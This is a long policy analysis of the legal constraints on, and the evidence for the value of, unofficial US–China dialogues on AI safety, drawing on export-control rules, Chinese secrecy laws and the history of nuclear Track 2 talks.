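American export controls apply to technical knowledge as well as goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the Export Administration Regulations, under which a person can "release" technology by talking about it or letting someone look at it. If an American engineer in Boston explains controlled technology to a Chinese citizen, the law treats this as an export to China, called a deemed export. U.S. permanent residents don't count as foreigners for this purpose. Telling the same person in Beijing or Singapore can also require a license.

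"Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Instructions for training a model probably qualify, but the opinion that AI companies should report accidents does not. An American can usually share ordinary technical information with a Chinese citizen without a license, because most of it falls into a low-level category called EAR99. The rules are much stricter for advanced chips and for organizations on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that may receive controlled items only under license.

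Two exclusions protect most scientific discussion. The regulations do not cover published information, which includes papers, public websites and talks at conferences open to the interested public. They also don't cover the results of fundamental research, meaning research that scientists ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. A university researcher can therefore usually discuss a result she is free to publish but hasn't written up yet, while an engineer whose company keeps the same result secret can't use this exclusion.

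Most unofficial dialogues are by invitation, so presenting unpublished information there does not make it "published" for export-control purposes. IEEE (2019), the international engineering association, explained to its members that a meeting is open only if all interested and technically qualified people can attend, at a reasonable fee, and may take notes. Participants can discuss a paper that is already public in any setting, whether or not the Chatham House Rule applies.

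Someone who willfully breaks these rules can face up to 20 years in prison, and the bureau can impose civil penalties even for an honest mistake.

### What an American may discuss with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence was the Chinese partner for the second IDAIS meeting, on March 10 and 11, 2024. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), FAR.AI's account, confirms this and names the academy's founding chairman, HongJiang Zhang, and its then chairman, Huang Tiejun, among the participants. The scientists agreed on their "red lines" and presented them to senior Chinese officials on the second day. The academy's leaders were among the statement's 24 signatories, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

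A year later the US government put the academy on the Entity List. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) accused it of acquiring and trying to acquire American items to support China's military modernization, and of developing large AI models and advanced chips "for defense purposes". The notice did not name any particular model or chip. The listing took effect on March 25, 2025, so it did not apply to the Beijing meeting. Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese AI Academy Asks to Be Removed From Entity List* (2025) reported that the academy objected, calling AI "a shared resource for humanity", and asked to be removed. The committee of American agencies that controls the list can add an organization by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

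Since the listing, anyone sending the academy an item covered by the export regulations has needed a license, and officials review applications with a presumption of denial. This includes EAR99 technology, which an American could normally share with a Chinese researcher. But the listing does not ban contact. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), last updated in November 2025, confirms that Americans may deal with listed organizations, though it describes every transaction with them as a "Red Flag" that calls for caution.

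The rules for a conversation with one of the academy's researchers work out roughly as follows:

| What the American does | Is a license needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Argues that AI systems should not copy themselves | No | An opinion is not technology |
| Explains a method from a published paper | No | Published information is excluded |
| Describes a university result that she is free to publish | Probably not | It should count as fundamental research |
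| Shares testing software that is free for anyone to download | Usually not | Most published software is excluded |
| Explains her company's secret training method | Probably yes | It is unpublished technology, even if its purpose is safety |
| Answers a follow-up question with an unpublished detail | Possibly | It depends on how technical the detail is and why it is unpublished |

The last case is the most likely to cause trouble at a dialogue. An engineer might discuss a published paper on making models refuse dangerous requests, and a listener might ask why the method failed on larger models. If she answers from her company's internal tests, she may move from an excluded subject to a controlled one. A further restriction applies to Americans who support certain military-intelligence work or advanced chip production in China, even if everything they share is public.

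The restrictions on the academy also apply to its employees and officers. They do not apply to former employees, although the bureau regards past employment as another red flag. For listed universities, the bureau distinguishes staff from students, who are not automatically covered. An organizer therefore needs to know each guest's current position.

Paying participants' expenses is less of a problem. IEEE told its members that they could pay for the travel, meals and hotels of people who worked for listed organizations, because the Entity List did not restrict such payments. An organizer could thus legally pay for an academy researcher to fly to Singapore, but might need a license to share unpublished information with him there.

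The list may soon cover more organizations. At present it does not automatically cover a legally separate subsidiary of a listed organization. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but then suspended it. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until January 10, 2027. If the rule returns, organizers will have to find out who owns a guest's employer.

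### Sanctions and informational materials

Economic sanctions can be much stricter than the Entity List. The Treasury Department blocks the assets of those on its list of "Specially Designated Nationals". *Program and Events FAQ* (2025), a university's guidance for event organizers, explains that Americans generally may not deal with them without a license. Paying such a person's hotel bill could therefore be illegal, even though paying for an employee of an organization that is only on the Entity List is not.

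Most of these sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which does not let the president block personal messages that transfer nothing of value, or the import and export of "information or informational materials" such as books and articles. The Treasury reads the exemption for informational materials as covering only work that already exists. An American can send a sanctioned scientist a finished paper, but if they write a new report together, the American may be providing a service that needs a license. Joint statements are therefore riskier than exchanges of published work when a sanctioned person takes part.

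### Company secrets and confidentiality agreements

AI company employees may break their duties to their employer without sharing any information that the government controls. Under American law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. This can include knowledge of what doesn't work, so an engineer who mentions a failed idea in casual conversation may reveal a trade secret.

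A participant who reveals her employer's confidential information without meaning harm probably isn't committing a crime. In an ordinary trade-secret case, a prosecutor must show that she meant to benefit someone other than the owner and knew she would harm the owner. Economic espionage, the charge that a judge overturned in Linwei Ding's case, is even less likely to apply if she had no foreign government in mind. But her employer could fire or sue her. Confidentiality agreements often cover more than trade secrets, and she can break one without meaning harm.

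A 2016 law protects employees who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an American official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime, but not those who reveal it to a Chinese scientist, however dangerous the AI system. Anyone who has held a security clearance, including former officials, must also keep classified information secret for life.

### What Chinese law stops participants from saying

Chinese participants face greater uncertainty because China's secrecy laws are broader and the authorities have more freedom to interpret them. The 2014 Counter-Espionage Law focused on state secrets and intelligence. The revised version, in force since July 1, 2023, also covers "documents, data, materials or items" related to national security and interests, but doesn't define those interests. Illegally providing such material to any foreign organization can count as espionage, even if the recipient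 doesn't work for an intelligence service.

The revised law could affect even a technical discussion. Suppose an American asks how many advanced chips a Beijing laboratory has, to help the group discuss limits on computing power. The figure may be unpublished and related to China's competition with the United States, so a cautious Chinese researcher would decline to answer. The law also lets security officers inspect electronic devices and bar Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they might endanger national security abroad.

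China's separate law on state secrets, revised in 2024, covers science and technology as well as defense and diplomacy. It also requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do some harm if leaked. A professor who has advised a ministry on a draft AI regulation might therefore be unable to discuss the draft, or even confirm that it exists. If a case comes to court, the secrecy authorities determine whether the information was a state secret, so a scholar can't easily know beforehand what counts as one. Company employees run a similar risk, because in 2021 China made illegally giving trade secrets to foreigners a specific crime.

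Many Chinese scholars need permission for contact with foreigners, including speaking at international events, and the rules vary between institutions. A scholar with permission to discuss technical standards may not want to answer a question about military AI. In 2022 Chinese authorities stopped several scholars from attending the annual conference of the Association for Asian Studies online.

A law in force since 2017 normally requires a foreign nonprofit without a registered office in China to have a Chinese partner when it holds an event there. The partner must obtain approval and notify the police in advance. Exchanges between universities or scientific institutions follow other rules. Both IDAIS meetings in China had a Chinese partner.

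China's secrecy laws also make silence hard to interpret. An American who gets no answer to a question about dangerous capabilities might suspect a secret military project, even if the Chinese scientist stayed silent only because they didn't know whether answering was legal. A scientist who responds by reading aloud from a published regulation may be evading the question or giving the fullest answer they safely can under the law.

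### Do unclear laws deter lawful talk?

The best American evidence that unclear rules deter lawful contact comes from IEEE. After the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, IEEE barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals. Chinese scientists protested, and within days the department clarified the rules and IEEE lifted the ban. According to IEEE's revised guidance, reviewing was legal because the exemption for published information covered it. IEEE had its own lawyers and still got this wrong at first, so a small nonprofit planning a dialogue could easily make the same mistake.

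IEEE had a similar experience with sanctions on Iran, though in that case it was following the government's own interpretation. In 2003 the Treasury ruled that editing papers by Iranian authors was a service that required a license, and IEEE restricted its work with them. The Treasury reversed this overly strict position in April 2004.

Commerce later added an exception that lets participants in standards bodies disclose certain low-level technology and software to companies on the Entity List while developing standards, according to *Commerce Revises Export Rules on Entity List Companies*. A dialogue about AI risk would not normally qualify, although two experts could have almost the same conversation in a standards committee without a license.

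Individual scientists have also reported fear. Yu Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers. The survey followed the China Initiative, a Justice Department program that had led to prosecutions of academics, several of which failed. The survey covered research in general, and its respondents were not a random sample, so it can't show how many people have turned down an invitation to an AI dialogue.

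In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns about AI risks. They wanted to warn the public and regulators rather than foreign scientists, but an employee who is afraid to speak to an American regulator is unlikely to feel freer speaking to scientists in Beijing. Guest and colleagues warned that institutions might also refuse to let staff attend if they feared losing valuable technical knowledge.

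Some critics think the American rules are too loose. Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) reported that two Chinese laboratories had written about 3,000 papers with foreign researchers since 2020. The sponsored research argued that the laboratories avoided background checks because they rarely received Western grants directly. The foundation campaigns against authoritarian governments and wants stricter rules, but its figures do show that existing laws have not stopped scientific cooperation with China. They can't show how much more cooperation there would have been without those laws.

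Better guidance would reduce some of this uncertainty. Bucknall and colleagues found that academics often have to check their partners against sanctions lists and their subject against the Commerce Department's list of controlled items, but that few of these procedures deal with the details of a particular technology. A researcher can learn from them that the Beijing Academy is on the Entity List, but not whether she needs a license to describe her unpublished test for deceptive behavior in AI models.

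## What rivals gain from unofficial contact

The security and legal risks of unofficial talks are worth taking only if the talks achieve something. Defenders claim that the talks help each side learn how the other sees a danger, let governments test ideas at little risk, give officials experts to consult, and keep some contact alive when official talks stop. There is good evidence that participants learn from each other. The evidence that governments then act differently is weaker, and most of it comes from participants.

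### Learning what the other side means

Retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan joined a Track 2 series on military AI in about 2020, when participants were drafting definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. He recalled in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* that the two sides had been "talking past each other" because the Chinese experts defined such weapons differently. Both sides understood the difference only after writing down their definitions.

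A former senior US official in the same series described an exercise in which one fictional country's weapon killed another country's pilot because of a faulty algorithm. Participants soon saw that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the first country could show how carefully it had tested the weapon. The Chinese side had preferred to discuss broad principles, and the official thought the exercise persuaded them to go into detail. The group then worked on guidelines for testing military AI and investigating accidents. In a less successful exchange, the Americans objected when a Chinese official proposed a 75% safety level. He then asked, perhaps as a joke, whether the cost was "one dead American".

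Nuclear experts had needed years to get past the same problem. APLN's *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* (2022) describes a Track 1.5 dialogue on nuclear weapons between Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, and two Chinese think tanks affiliated with the army and the foreign ministry. According to APLN, the Americans usually took "strategic stability" to mean preventing nuclear crises and arms races, while the Chinese used it to cover the whole of foreign policy. The two governments could therefore have promised each other strategic stability while agreeing on almost nothing.

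This is the best-supported benefit, because participants can point to a definition that changed without having to show that a government changed its policy, but it is limited. *Taking Stock* (Roberts, 2020) reviews several Track 1.5 nuclear dialogues with China. According to Hecker's summary of that review in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), the dialogues improved each side's understanding of the other's doctrine and fears but produced no lasting policy change and did little to reduce mistrust. In *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China* (2014), Wheeler similarly thought such talks were worth continuing as long as nobody expected too much.

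The American participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue describe similar benefits. Edelman said in the Brookings podcast that Americans constantly complain that technology is moving faster than government, but that it was "a really important statement" to hear the same from Beijing. Hass said that progress over seven years had been "very jagged", with some meetings achieving nothing before a sudden improvement. That may be true, but it makes the dialogue hard to judge, because its supporters can always say that improvement will follow an unproductive year.

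### Trying out ideas before negotiating

China suspended several military channels after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Sarah Beran, then a White House official, told NPR that before negotiating to restore them, the administration used Track 2 meetings to raise practical questions, such as how senior the officials in renewed talks should be and what they should discuss. Biden and Xi agreed to resume military talks when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023.

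Beran's account is the strongest evidence that governments find the talks useful, because she describes how her own government used them. She now has an interest in the subject, as the incoming president of a nonprofit that runs Track 2 dialogues. Her account also doesn't show that officials needed the talks. Both presidents wanted a successful summit in 2023, and their diplomats might have settled the same questions a few weeks later without outside help.

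Edelman makes the more modest claim that officials don't have time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies, so outsiders can do the early work and governments can use or ignore the results. The talks require very little from a government, so they could be worthwhile even if officials ignored most of the ideas.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan told NPR that this "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level". Another participant in his series told DefenseScoop that without Track 2, AI would probably not have been among the seven subjects on which the leaders announced results at the 2023 summit. Officials on both sides, this person said, first had to become comfortable with the subject.

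The timing fits. Shanahan named AI in nuclear command as one of the dangers that had drawn him to the talks. The American participants met Pentagon officials before the May 2024 session in Thailand and planned to meet them again afterwards, so an idea from the talks could have reached the US government. The Americans hoped their Chinese counterparts were briefing Beijing too, but did not say they knew this.

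But there are other explanations. The United States had already committed to human control in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, point out that neither country made its policy depend on the other's. Each supported human control for its own reasons, and they negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. If so, Track 2 did not win a concession from China. The talks may still have helped Chinese officials see the statement as harmless, which would be a real contribution, but the public evidence does not support the claim that the statement was "only possible" because of them.

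### Pugwash and the experts governments consult

Pugwash has a longer record, and researchers have been able to check part of it since some Soviet archives opened. At a Pugwash conference in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed monitoring a nuclear test ban with sealed, automatic seismic stations, known as "black boxes". That December Khrushchev told Kennedy he would accept three on Soviet territory. The idea had gone from an unofficial meeting to the top of the Soviet government within months, but the two countries still could not agree on inspections. Their 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests, so the boxes were unnecessary.

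Scholars most often cite the case of missile defense. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, defended anti-missile systems as a way of saving lives. Five years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty that strictly limited them. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that Pugwash and a smaller Soviet–American study group had helped convince Soviet scientists, and through them the leadership, that such defenses would drive an arms race. But Pugwash was probably one of several causes. The United States had also begun building its own system, which gave Moscow something to bargain for, and the Soviet system had serious technical problems.

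Evangelista also found that outside experts had trouble reaching the leaders of a centralized state, but that policy could change quickly once they did. If China works the same way, one participant who advises the leadership may matter more than 20 who don't. The historian Zuoyue Wang, who studied American and Chinese scientists in arms control, concluded that they could effectively promote international discussions, which is a weaker claim than saying they produce agreements.

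Unofficial contact seems to create experts whom governments can consult. Siegfried Hecker, then director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, met Sun Xiangli in Beijing in 1994. She had been a master's student at an institute that models nuclear warheads. She later held visiting posts at Stanford University and now directs arms control research at a center of China's nuclear weapons academy. APLN reported that Chinese officers who handled nuclear weapons eventually joined the nuclear dialogues as well.

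Governments don't necessarily listen to such people. Hecker visited North Korea seven times and briefed every US administration from George W. Bush's to Biden's on the country's nuclear program. By his own account, his assessments had little effect on policy.

### Contact when official talks stop

In July 2026, American and Chinese experts met at a training center near Beijing to discuss nuclear security. Their governments had opened the center together ten years earlier, but rivalry between them had since derailed their official cooperation. This Track 2 dialogue had still met several times since 2018, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI 2026), an American nonprofit that co-hosted it.

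It is much harder to show that such meetings prevent anything than to show that they continue. They can also stop, as when China severely restricted foreign travel for the nuclear specialists Hecker worked with after 2013, and when the pandemic interrupted his workshops in 2020. But official channels can fail just when they are most needed. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defense secretary tried to call his counterpart on a crisis line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. An AI incident channel could fail in the same way, and scientists who already knew each other might then be among the few people still talking.

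### What a fair test would need

Shanahan, Edelman, Hass and Hecker all took part in the talks they praise. That gives them knowledge outsiders lack, but also a reason to believe their time was well spent. To find out whether a dialogue had an effect, a researcher would have to estimate what the governments would have done without it.

A researcher could start with a complete list of the participants' proposals, including those that failed. Suppose participants in a dialogue made 50 recommendations and the two governments adopted five. If governments also adopted a tenth of similar proposals that nobody had raised at a dialogue, the talks may have added nothing. The researcher would also need dated records of what officials thought before and after a participant briefed them.

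Interruptions unrelated to politics could also help. The pandemic stopped some dialogues while others moved online, so researchers could check whether official work slowed more on the subjects whose dialogues had stopped. The comparison would be rough, because organizers probably worked hardest to save the dialogues they thought most useful. No such study of the AI dialogues appears to exist, and the Chinese side's records may stay closed for decades.

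### Intelligence flows both ways

Jeannette Chu, the senior export-control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, sees talking to China about AI as a form of national self-preservation. In Chow's article, she said that talks show where China is going and its "successes and failures". She argued that a country that refuses to talk loses the chance to understand its rival's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. She was speaking about official dialogue, but her reasoning applies to unofficial contact too.

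The history of nuclear contacts supports her. In the early 1980s Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited China's nuclear test site as a private citizen. He picked up rock samples in the tunnels and gave them to Los Alamos for analysis, according to Hecker. Five more Americans visited in 1990, and their hosts knew that three of them worked in intelligence analysis. Information about the tunnels' geology and depth later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely, according to the magazine of AFSA, the association of American diplomats. A ban on contact would have protected some American secrets but prevented the United States from getting this information.

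Chinese participants gather information as well. The former official in Shanahan's series assumed that someone at every meeting had the job of collecting information on the Americans. The official didn't mind, telling DefenseScoop, "We actually want to impart information," and adding that an intelligence report would get it to Beijing faster.

Which side gains more depends partly on which is ahead. Hecker acknowledged that China, which had conducted far fewer nuclear tests, had more to learn from American weapons scientists than the Americans had to learn from China. The same may be true of AI, where the strongest models are American. Americans can also study many Chinese AI systems without meeting anyone, because Chinese developers release almost all of their models openly, as MacCarthy and Schonander note. But Americans still need to talk to people to learn what Chinese developers and their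 government are afraid of, since they can't learn that from a downloaded model.

### The case against talking

Skeptics see Beran's success story differently, because China withdrew a channel that the United States valued and American officials then spent more than a year trying to recover it. If Washington wants talks more than Beijing does, Beijing can demand concessions in return, perhaps a softer statement on Taiwan or a pause in sanctions. The United States would then make concessions just to get a meeting, before China has agreed to anything.

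Talks can also waste time. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who favors talks, made this argument in the newsletter ChinaTalk before the September 2026 summit. Long negotiations preserve the status quo, which is probably what China wants in some areas. The US and Chinese governments may also both like to look responsible while putting off binding rules. Even a signed agreement may achieve little. In 2015 the two countries agreed not to steal trade secrets by hacking to help their companies compete, but neither trusted the other to judge a hacker's intent, and the agreement did not last.

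An unofficial dialogue can become a substitute for the action it was meant to prepare. Pacific Forum's nuclear dialogue had two main purposes, to learn China's priorities and to lay a foundation for official talks (Pacific Forum, 2024). About 80 people attended the ninth round, and the organizers' report on it, *US-China Strategic Nuclear Relations* (Pacific Forum, 2015), was subtitled "Time to Move to Track-1 Dialogue". The dialogue taught its participants a great deal but did not achieve its second purpose. Regular official talks did not follow, and the American side suspended the series in 2019, after about 15 years.

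Kimmel also measured how much practitioners disagree about what is possible. He asked 13 people to rate 12 potential topics for an official AI safety dialogue from 1 to 5, first for feasibility and then for value. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety or took part in Track 2 talks.

Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable. But the former officials thought meaningful progress was more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to fix security flaws in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, some of the highest scores went to keeping AI from helping terrorists and other non-state groups build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

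Kimmel recruited his 13 respondents through his own contacts and referrals, and they are too few to represent either profession. Their ratings concern official talks, so they don't show that unofficial ones are useless. The gap between the groups is still a warning, because the former officials had watched earlier talks with China fail and may know better than the scientists what survives a political crisis. But they may also be judging AI by older disputes that were less urgent to both sides.

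One answer to the skeptics is MacCarthy and Schonander's proposal that the two governments use their official dialogue to exchange methods for testing and controlling AI. Neither government would have to make concessions first or in return, or delay its own safety measures while the exchange continues. But the exchange would not restrain a government that had decided to take risks, and neither would Track 2. Scott Kennedy told NPR that there was a vacuum of leadership between the two countries and that "Track Twos don't fill that vacuum".

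### The nuclear laboratory exchanges

The United States and China have cut off a scientific channel over fears of espionage before. Their nuclear weapons scientists had been visiting each other since the late 1970s, and the Americans learned things that worried them. In 1994 Hecker and his colleagues concluded that China had apparently not designed its warheads to prevent a nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive inside went off by accident. But the hosts could still hide a lot. That October, China carried out a nuclear test without Hecker's knowledge while he was visiting the weapons academy in Mianyang.

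The US government approved a regular exchange program in 1994 but kept it narrow. Prindle (1998), a manager at one of the American laboratories involved, described the program in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* while it was still running. No government officials joined the exchanges and no money went to China, but officials from six American agencies and offices supervised the work. The scientists discussed how to guard and account for nuclear material, how to verify a ban on nuclear tests and how to control exports. The US embassy considered a 1997 workshop on export controls extremely valuable because it provided the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear establishment. The Chinese were also cautious, and one institute declined a joint study of seismic signals from mining in both countries for fear of revealing how powerful past nuclear tests had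 been.

The program ended because of a spy scandal. In 1995 a Chinese informant had given the CIA evidence that China possessed secret details of the W-88, a modern American warhead. In October 1998 Christopher Cox's committee, which was already investigating the satellite companies Loral and Hughes, extended its inquiry to the laboratories. The declassified Cox Report appeared on May 25, 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* (1999). The committee alleged that the exchanges had made it easier for China to target American weapons scientists. It added that the US government had never definitively assessed whether the benefits outweighed the risks.

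Di Capua (1999), in *The Cox Report and the US*, replied that the laboratories had recognized the danger from the start and taken precautions that the committee did not discuss. He worked on Chinese affairs at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, so he was defending his own field. His reply made little difference by then, because China broke off contact with the American laboratories, and Congress and US agencies strongly discouraged any attempt to restore it.

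US intelligence agencies concluded in April 1999 that China had stolen secrets and that these had probably sped up its weapons program, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. But no public evidence shows that the secrets leaked through the exchange program. Its joint projects began in 1997, two years after the informant came forward, so they cannot have been the source of what he revealed, though earlier visits could have been. Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), in *The Cox Committee Report*, quoted an official review that could not determine how much of China's progress came from spying, contact with foreign scientists, publications or its own work.

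The main suspect, Wen Ho Lee, was an American scientist at Los Alamos, not a Chinese visitor. He pleaded guilty to mishandling restricted information, but prosecutors never charged him with giving it to China. Ending the exchanges did remove one opportunity for Chinese intelligence to approach people like him, though nobody can say how often it would have been used.

Hecker's own account contains a better argument for caution than the committee's. He believes the Chinese scientists mainly wanted to learn how American laboratories recruited people, organized research and tested their results. China's weapons academy later rebuilt itself along similar lines. Rules against sharing classified designs could not have kept China from learning these practices. But China could also learn them from the many students who came home from American universities, and it did so after the exchanges had ended.

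The United States lost its direct link to China's warhead designers when discussions of warhead safety and how to verify a test ban had only just begun. The Americans kept working with China's civilian nuclear institutes, and before the 2008 Beijing Olympics they helped improve security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. Hecker believes some of these improvements spread to military sites, but without the direct link he cannot be sure how many. Meanwhile, the academy kept cooperating with Russian weapons laboratories, at least until 2020.

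In late 2003 Linton Brooks, who ran the US nuclear weapons agency, wrote to say that he was willing to resume the exchanges. Qian Shaojun, the Chinese general in charge, wanted a new letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". The Cox Report had humiliated China's weapons scientists, whose relatives now suspected them of copying American designs. Brooks could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial", and the program never resumed. Qian had asked only for a statement, though a skeptic could call it a concession demanded in return for talks.

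Unofficial contacts continued despite the official quarrel. John Lewis, a Stanford political scientist, had never worked for the weapons laboratories, and the Cox Report did not affect his relations with China's nuclear organizations. Hecker joined him at Stanford in 2005 and was soon meeting many of the same Chinese scientists again. At first they told him that nuclear terrorism was not a problem in China. After several visits and workshops they changed their minds, and Chinese agencies worked with American ones to secure nuclear sites before the Olympics. The account of Hecker's success again comes mainly from Hecker himself, but the security work is documented.

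## The safeguards organizers use and what each one protects against

Organizers can reduce most of these dangers, but a safeguard against one harm often makes another worse. The fullest advice is in a 2023 guide by Guest and colleagues, written when few AI safety dialogues had taken place. They studied a series of workshops on AI ethics that began in 2019, the Pugwash conferences, and the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where scientists drew up safety guidelines for genetic engineering. They also read handbooks on Track 2 diplomacy and drew on their own work in AI governance.

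Guest and colleagues acknowledged the limits of this evidence. By their count, only 12 of Asilomar's 139 participants came from countries not allied with the United States. The handbooks mainly concern violent conflicts, often between groups within one country. The three researchers also had little experience of safety dialogues themselves. Their method could not show whether a recommendation works, and they told organizers to depart from a recommendation where its reasoning didn't fit.

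Evidence of what organizers do comes mostly from their own summaries, funders' grant records and a few interviews. A safeguard counts as documented below if someone involved has publicly described using it, which is weaker evidence than an independent check.

### Before the meeting

Neutral funding protects mainly against influence by a sponsor. Guest and colleagues recommended foundations without strong ties to a political party or a reputation for being especially hostile or friendly to the other country. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has taken money from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, according to the Brookings Institution's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Neither belongs to the American or Chinese government. But Minderoo's co-founder, Andrew Forrest, made his fortune from an Australian mining company that sells most of its iron ore to China,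 so a determined critic could still find a motive.

The grants behind IDAIS are also public. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two, worth $450,000 in total, for 2025 and 2026. Good Ventures, another American foundation, reports that its partner Open Philanthropy recommended a further $1,167,513 for the Safe AI Forum. Open Philanthropy made those grants as part of its work on the potential risks of advanced AI. The funders may not favor Washington or Beijing, but they do take a side on whether AI is dangerous, so someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated could call the dialogue advocacy.

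Some organizers accept money from sponsors close to one side. In December 2025 the China-United States Exchange Foundation (CUSEF) supported a dialogue in Beijing that covered AI and nuclear security, and its president moderated several of the panels, according to CUSEF (2025). The foundation is based in Hong Kong, and its founder, Tung Chee-hwa, was for years a vice-chairman of China's national political advisory body. The foundation announced its support openly, but a sponsor who also chairs the discussion can influence which questions people ask.

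Choosing participants carefully can reduce all three harms. Guest and colleagues wanted people who follow rules, have good connections and are willing to look beyond official positions. In China, well-connected people who are willing to do this may be hard to find. To prevent leaks, they suggested that organizers consider excluding researchers who work directly on the most advanced systems, unless they would add a lot. This would leave out some of the people who best understand the dangers.

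Background checks can confirm a guest's job but not the guest's loyalties. Dickson Yeo, who recruited Americans for Chinese intelligence, really was a doctoral student. Even an accurate guest list can omit important background. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations published the names of both delegations to its October 2025 dialogue on the digital economy and listed the American leader, Dennis Blair, as a visiting professor at the University of North Carolina. The Chinese delegates surely knew that Blair is also a retired admiral who was US director of national intelligence from 2009 to 2010, but an ordinary reader of the list would not.

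Organizers can help prevent leaks by screening the agenda, which includes choosing sources as well as subjects. When the Brookings and Tsinghua teams began a glossary of military AI terms, they compared definitions that their governments had already published, so nobody had to reveal how a weapon worked to explain what "autonomous" meant.

Guest and colleagues also wanted agendas to avoid military uses of AI. They feared that talk of AI's dangers would convince some listeners that AI was powerful and that their own side must have it first. They had repeatedly seen colleagues react this way, and military subjects seemed especially likely to provoke the reaction. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has concentrated on national security since 2019, so its organizers clearly took a different view. The guide was written for meetings of AI scientists about accidents, so its advice on this point may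 not suit meetings of retired generals.

A legal review checks the list of invitees against sanctions and export-control lists, and checks that prepared remarks comply with the rules on sharing technology. It fails when someone asks a question the lawyer didn't foresee. Guest and colleagues made no recommendation about legal review, and public accounts of the AI dialogues contain little about it, so it is best treated as sensible advice that some organizers may follow privately.

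Getting clearance from employers is also mainly a recommendation. Guest and Williams expected some companies to fear leaks, and such a company can approve an employee's remarks in advance. But whoever approves the remarks can also shape them. A company might remove mention of a safety failure that conflicts with its marketing, and a Chinese institution might add an official talking point. The audience would then hear an institution's position from someone who claims to speak personally.

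Telling governments about a meeting beforehand protects against mixed signals, because officials can point out that a proposal clashes with a negotiation already under way. The Americans at the 2024 talks in Thailand met Pentagon officials first, DefenseScoop reported. The safeguard fails if an official says nothing and participants take the silence as approval. It can also backfire if an official uses the briefing to give participants a message that they then present as their own idea.

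### During the meeting

At the start of a meeting, facilitators can remind everyone that they represent only themselves. As Edelman said bluntly in the Brookings podcast, "we are not the government". The reminder is easy to give and may keep a listener from mistaking a guess for an official offer. It is less effective when a speaker's career or other remarks suggest that they represent someone else.

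Unofficial visitors can easily seem to speak for their government, as a trip in April 2026 shows. Three Americans spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing discussing the risk that humans lose control of AI, about two weeks before Trump and Xi met. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) wrote that they had gone as researchers and policy practitioners, not as government representatives, but in the next sentence they wrote that they had "made the American case". Steven Kelly is a retired FBI agent who served twice on the National Security Council staff, and Mark Beall had directed AI strategy at a Pentagon center. A Chinese listener could reasonably have wondered whether they were presenting their own views or the U.S. government's.

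A ban on technical specifics is the most direct protection against capability transfer. Guest and colleagues advised organizers to set clear rules against sharing insights that would help someone build stronger AI, and to keep discussion conceptual where possible. They thought the danger was small because researchers who want to share such insights can publish them, and those who don't will probably be careful in front of foreign rivals. This argument applies better to deliberate sharing than to accidental disclosure.

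The ban is hard to enforce. The facilitator may not know enough about AI to notice that a detail is new, and interrupting an engineer reveals that the subject is sensitive. It is better to design the exercise so that nobody needs the detail. The military AI group that met in Thailand set its scenarios in invented countries, including "Green-Land" and "Blue-Land", which let participants discuss an accident without describing either side's real weapons.

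Good facilitation mainly prevents misunderstanding. Guest and colleagues described a case from Peter Jones, a Canadian expert on Track 2 diplomacy, in which each side believed its own politics were messy and the other's were orderly, so each waited for the other to move first. Jones broke the deadlock by pointing out that both held the same belief. The US and Chinese governments could easily make the same mistake, since each tends to see a plan behind the other's confusion.

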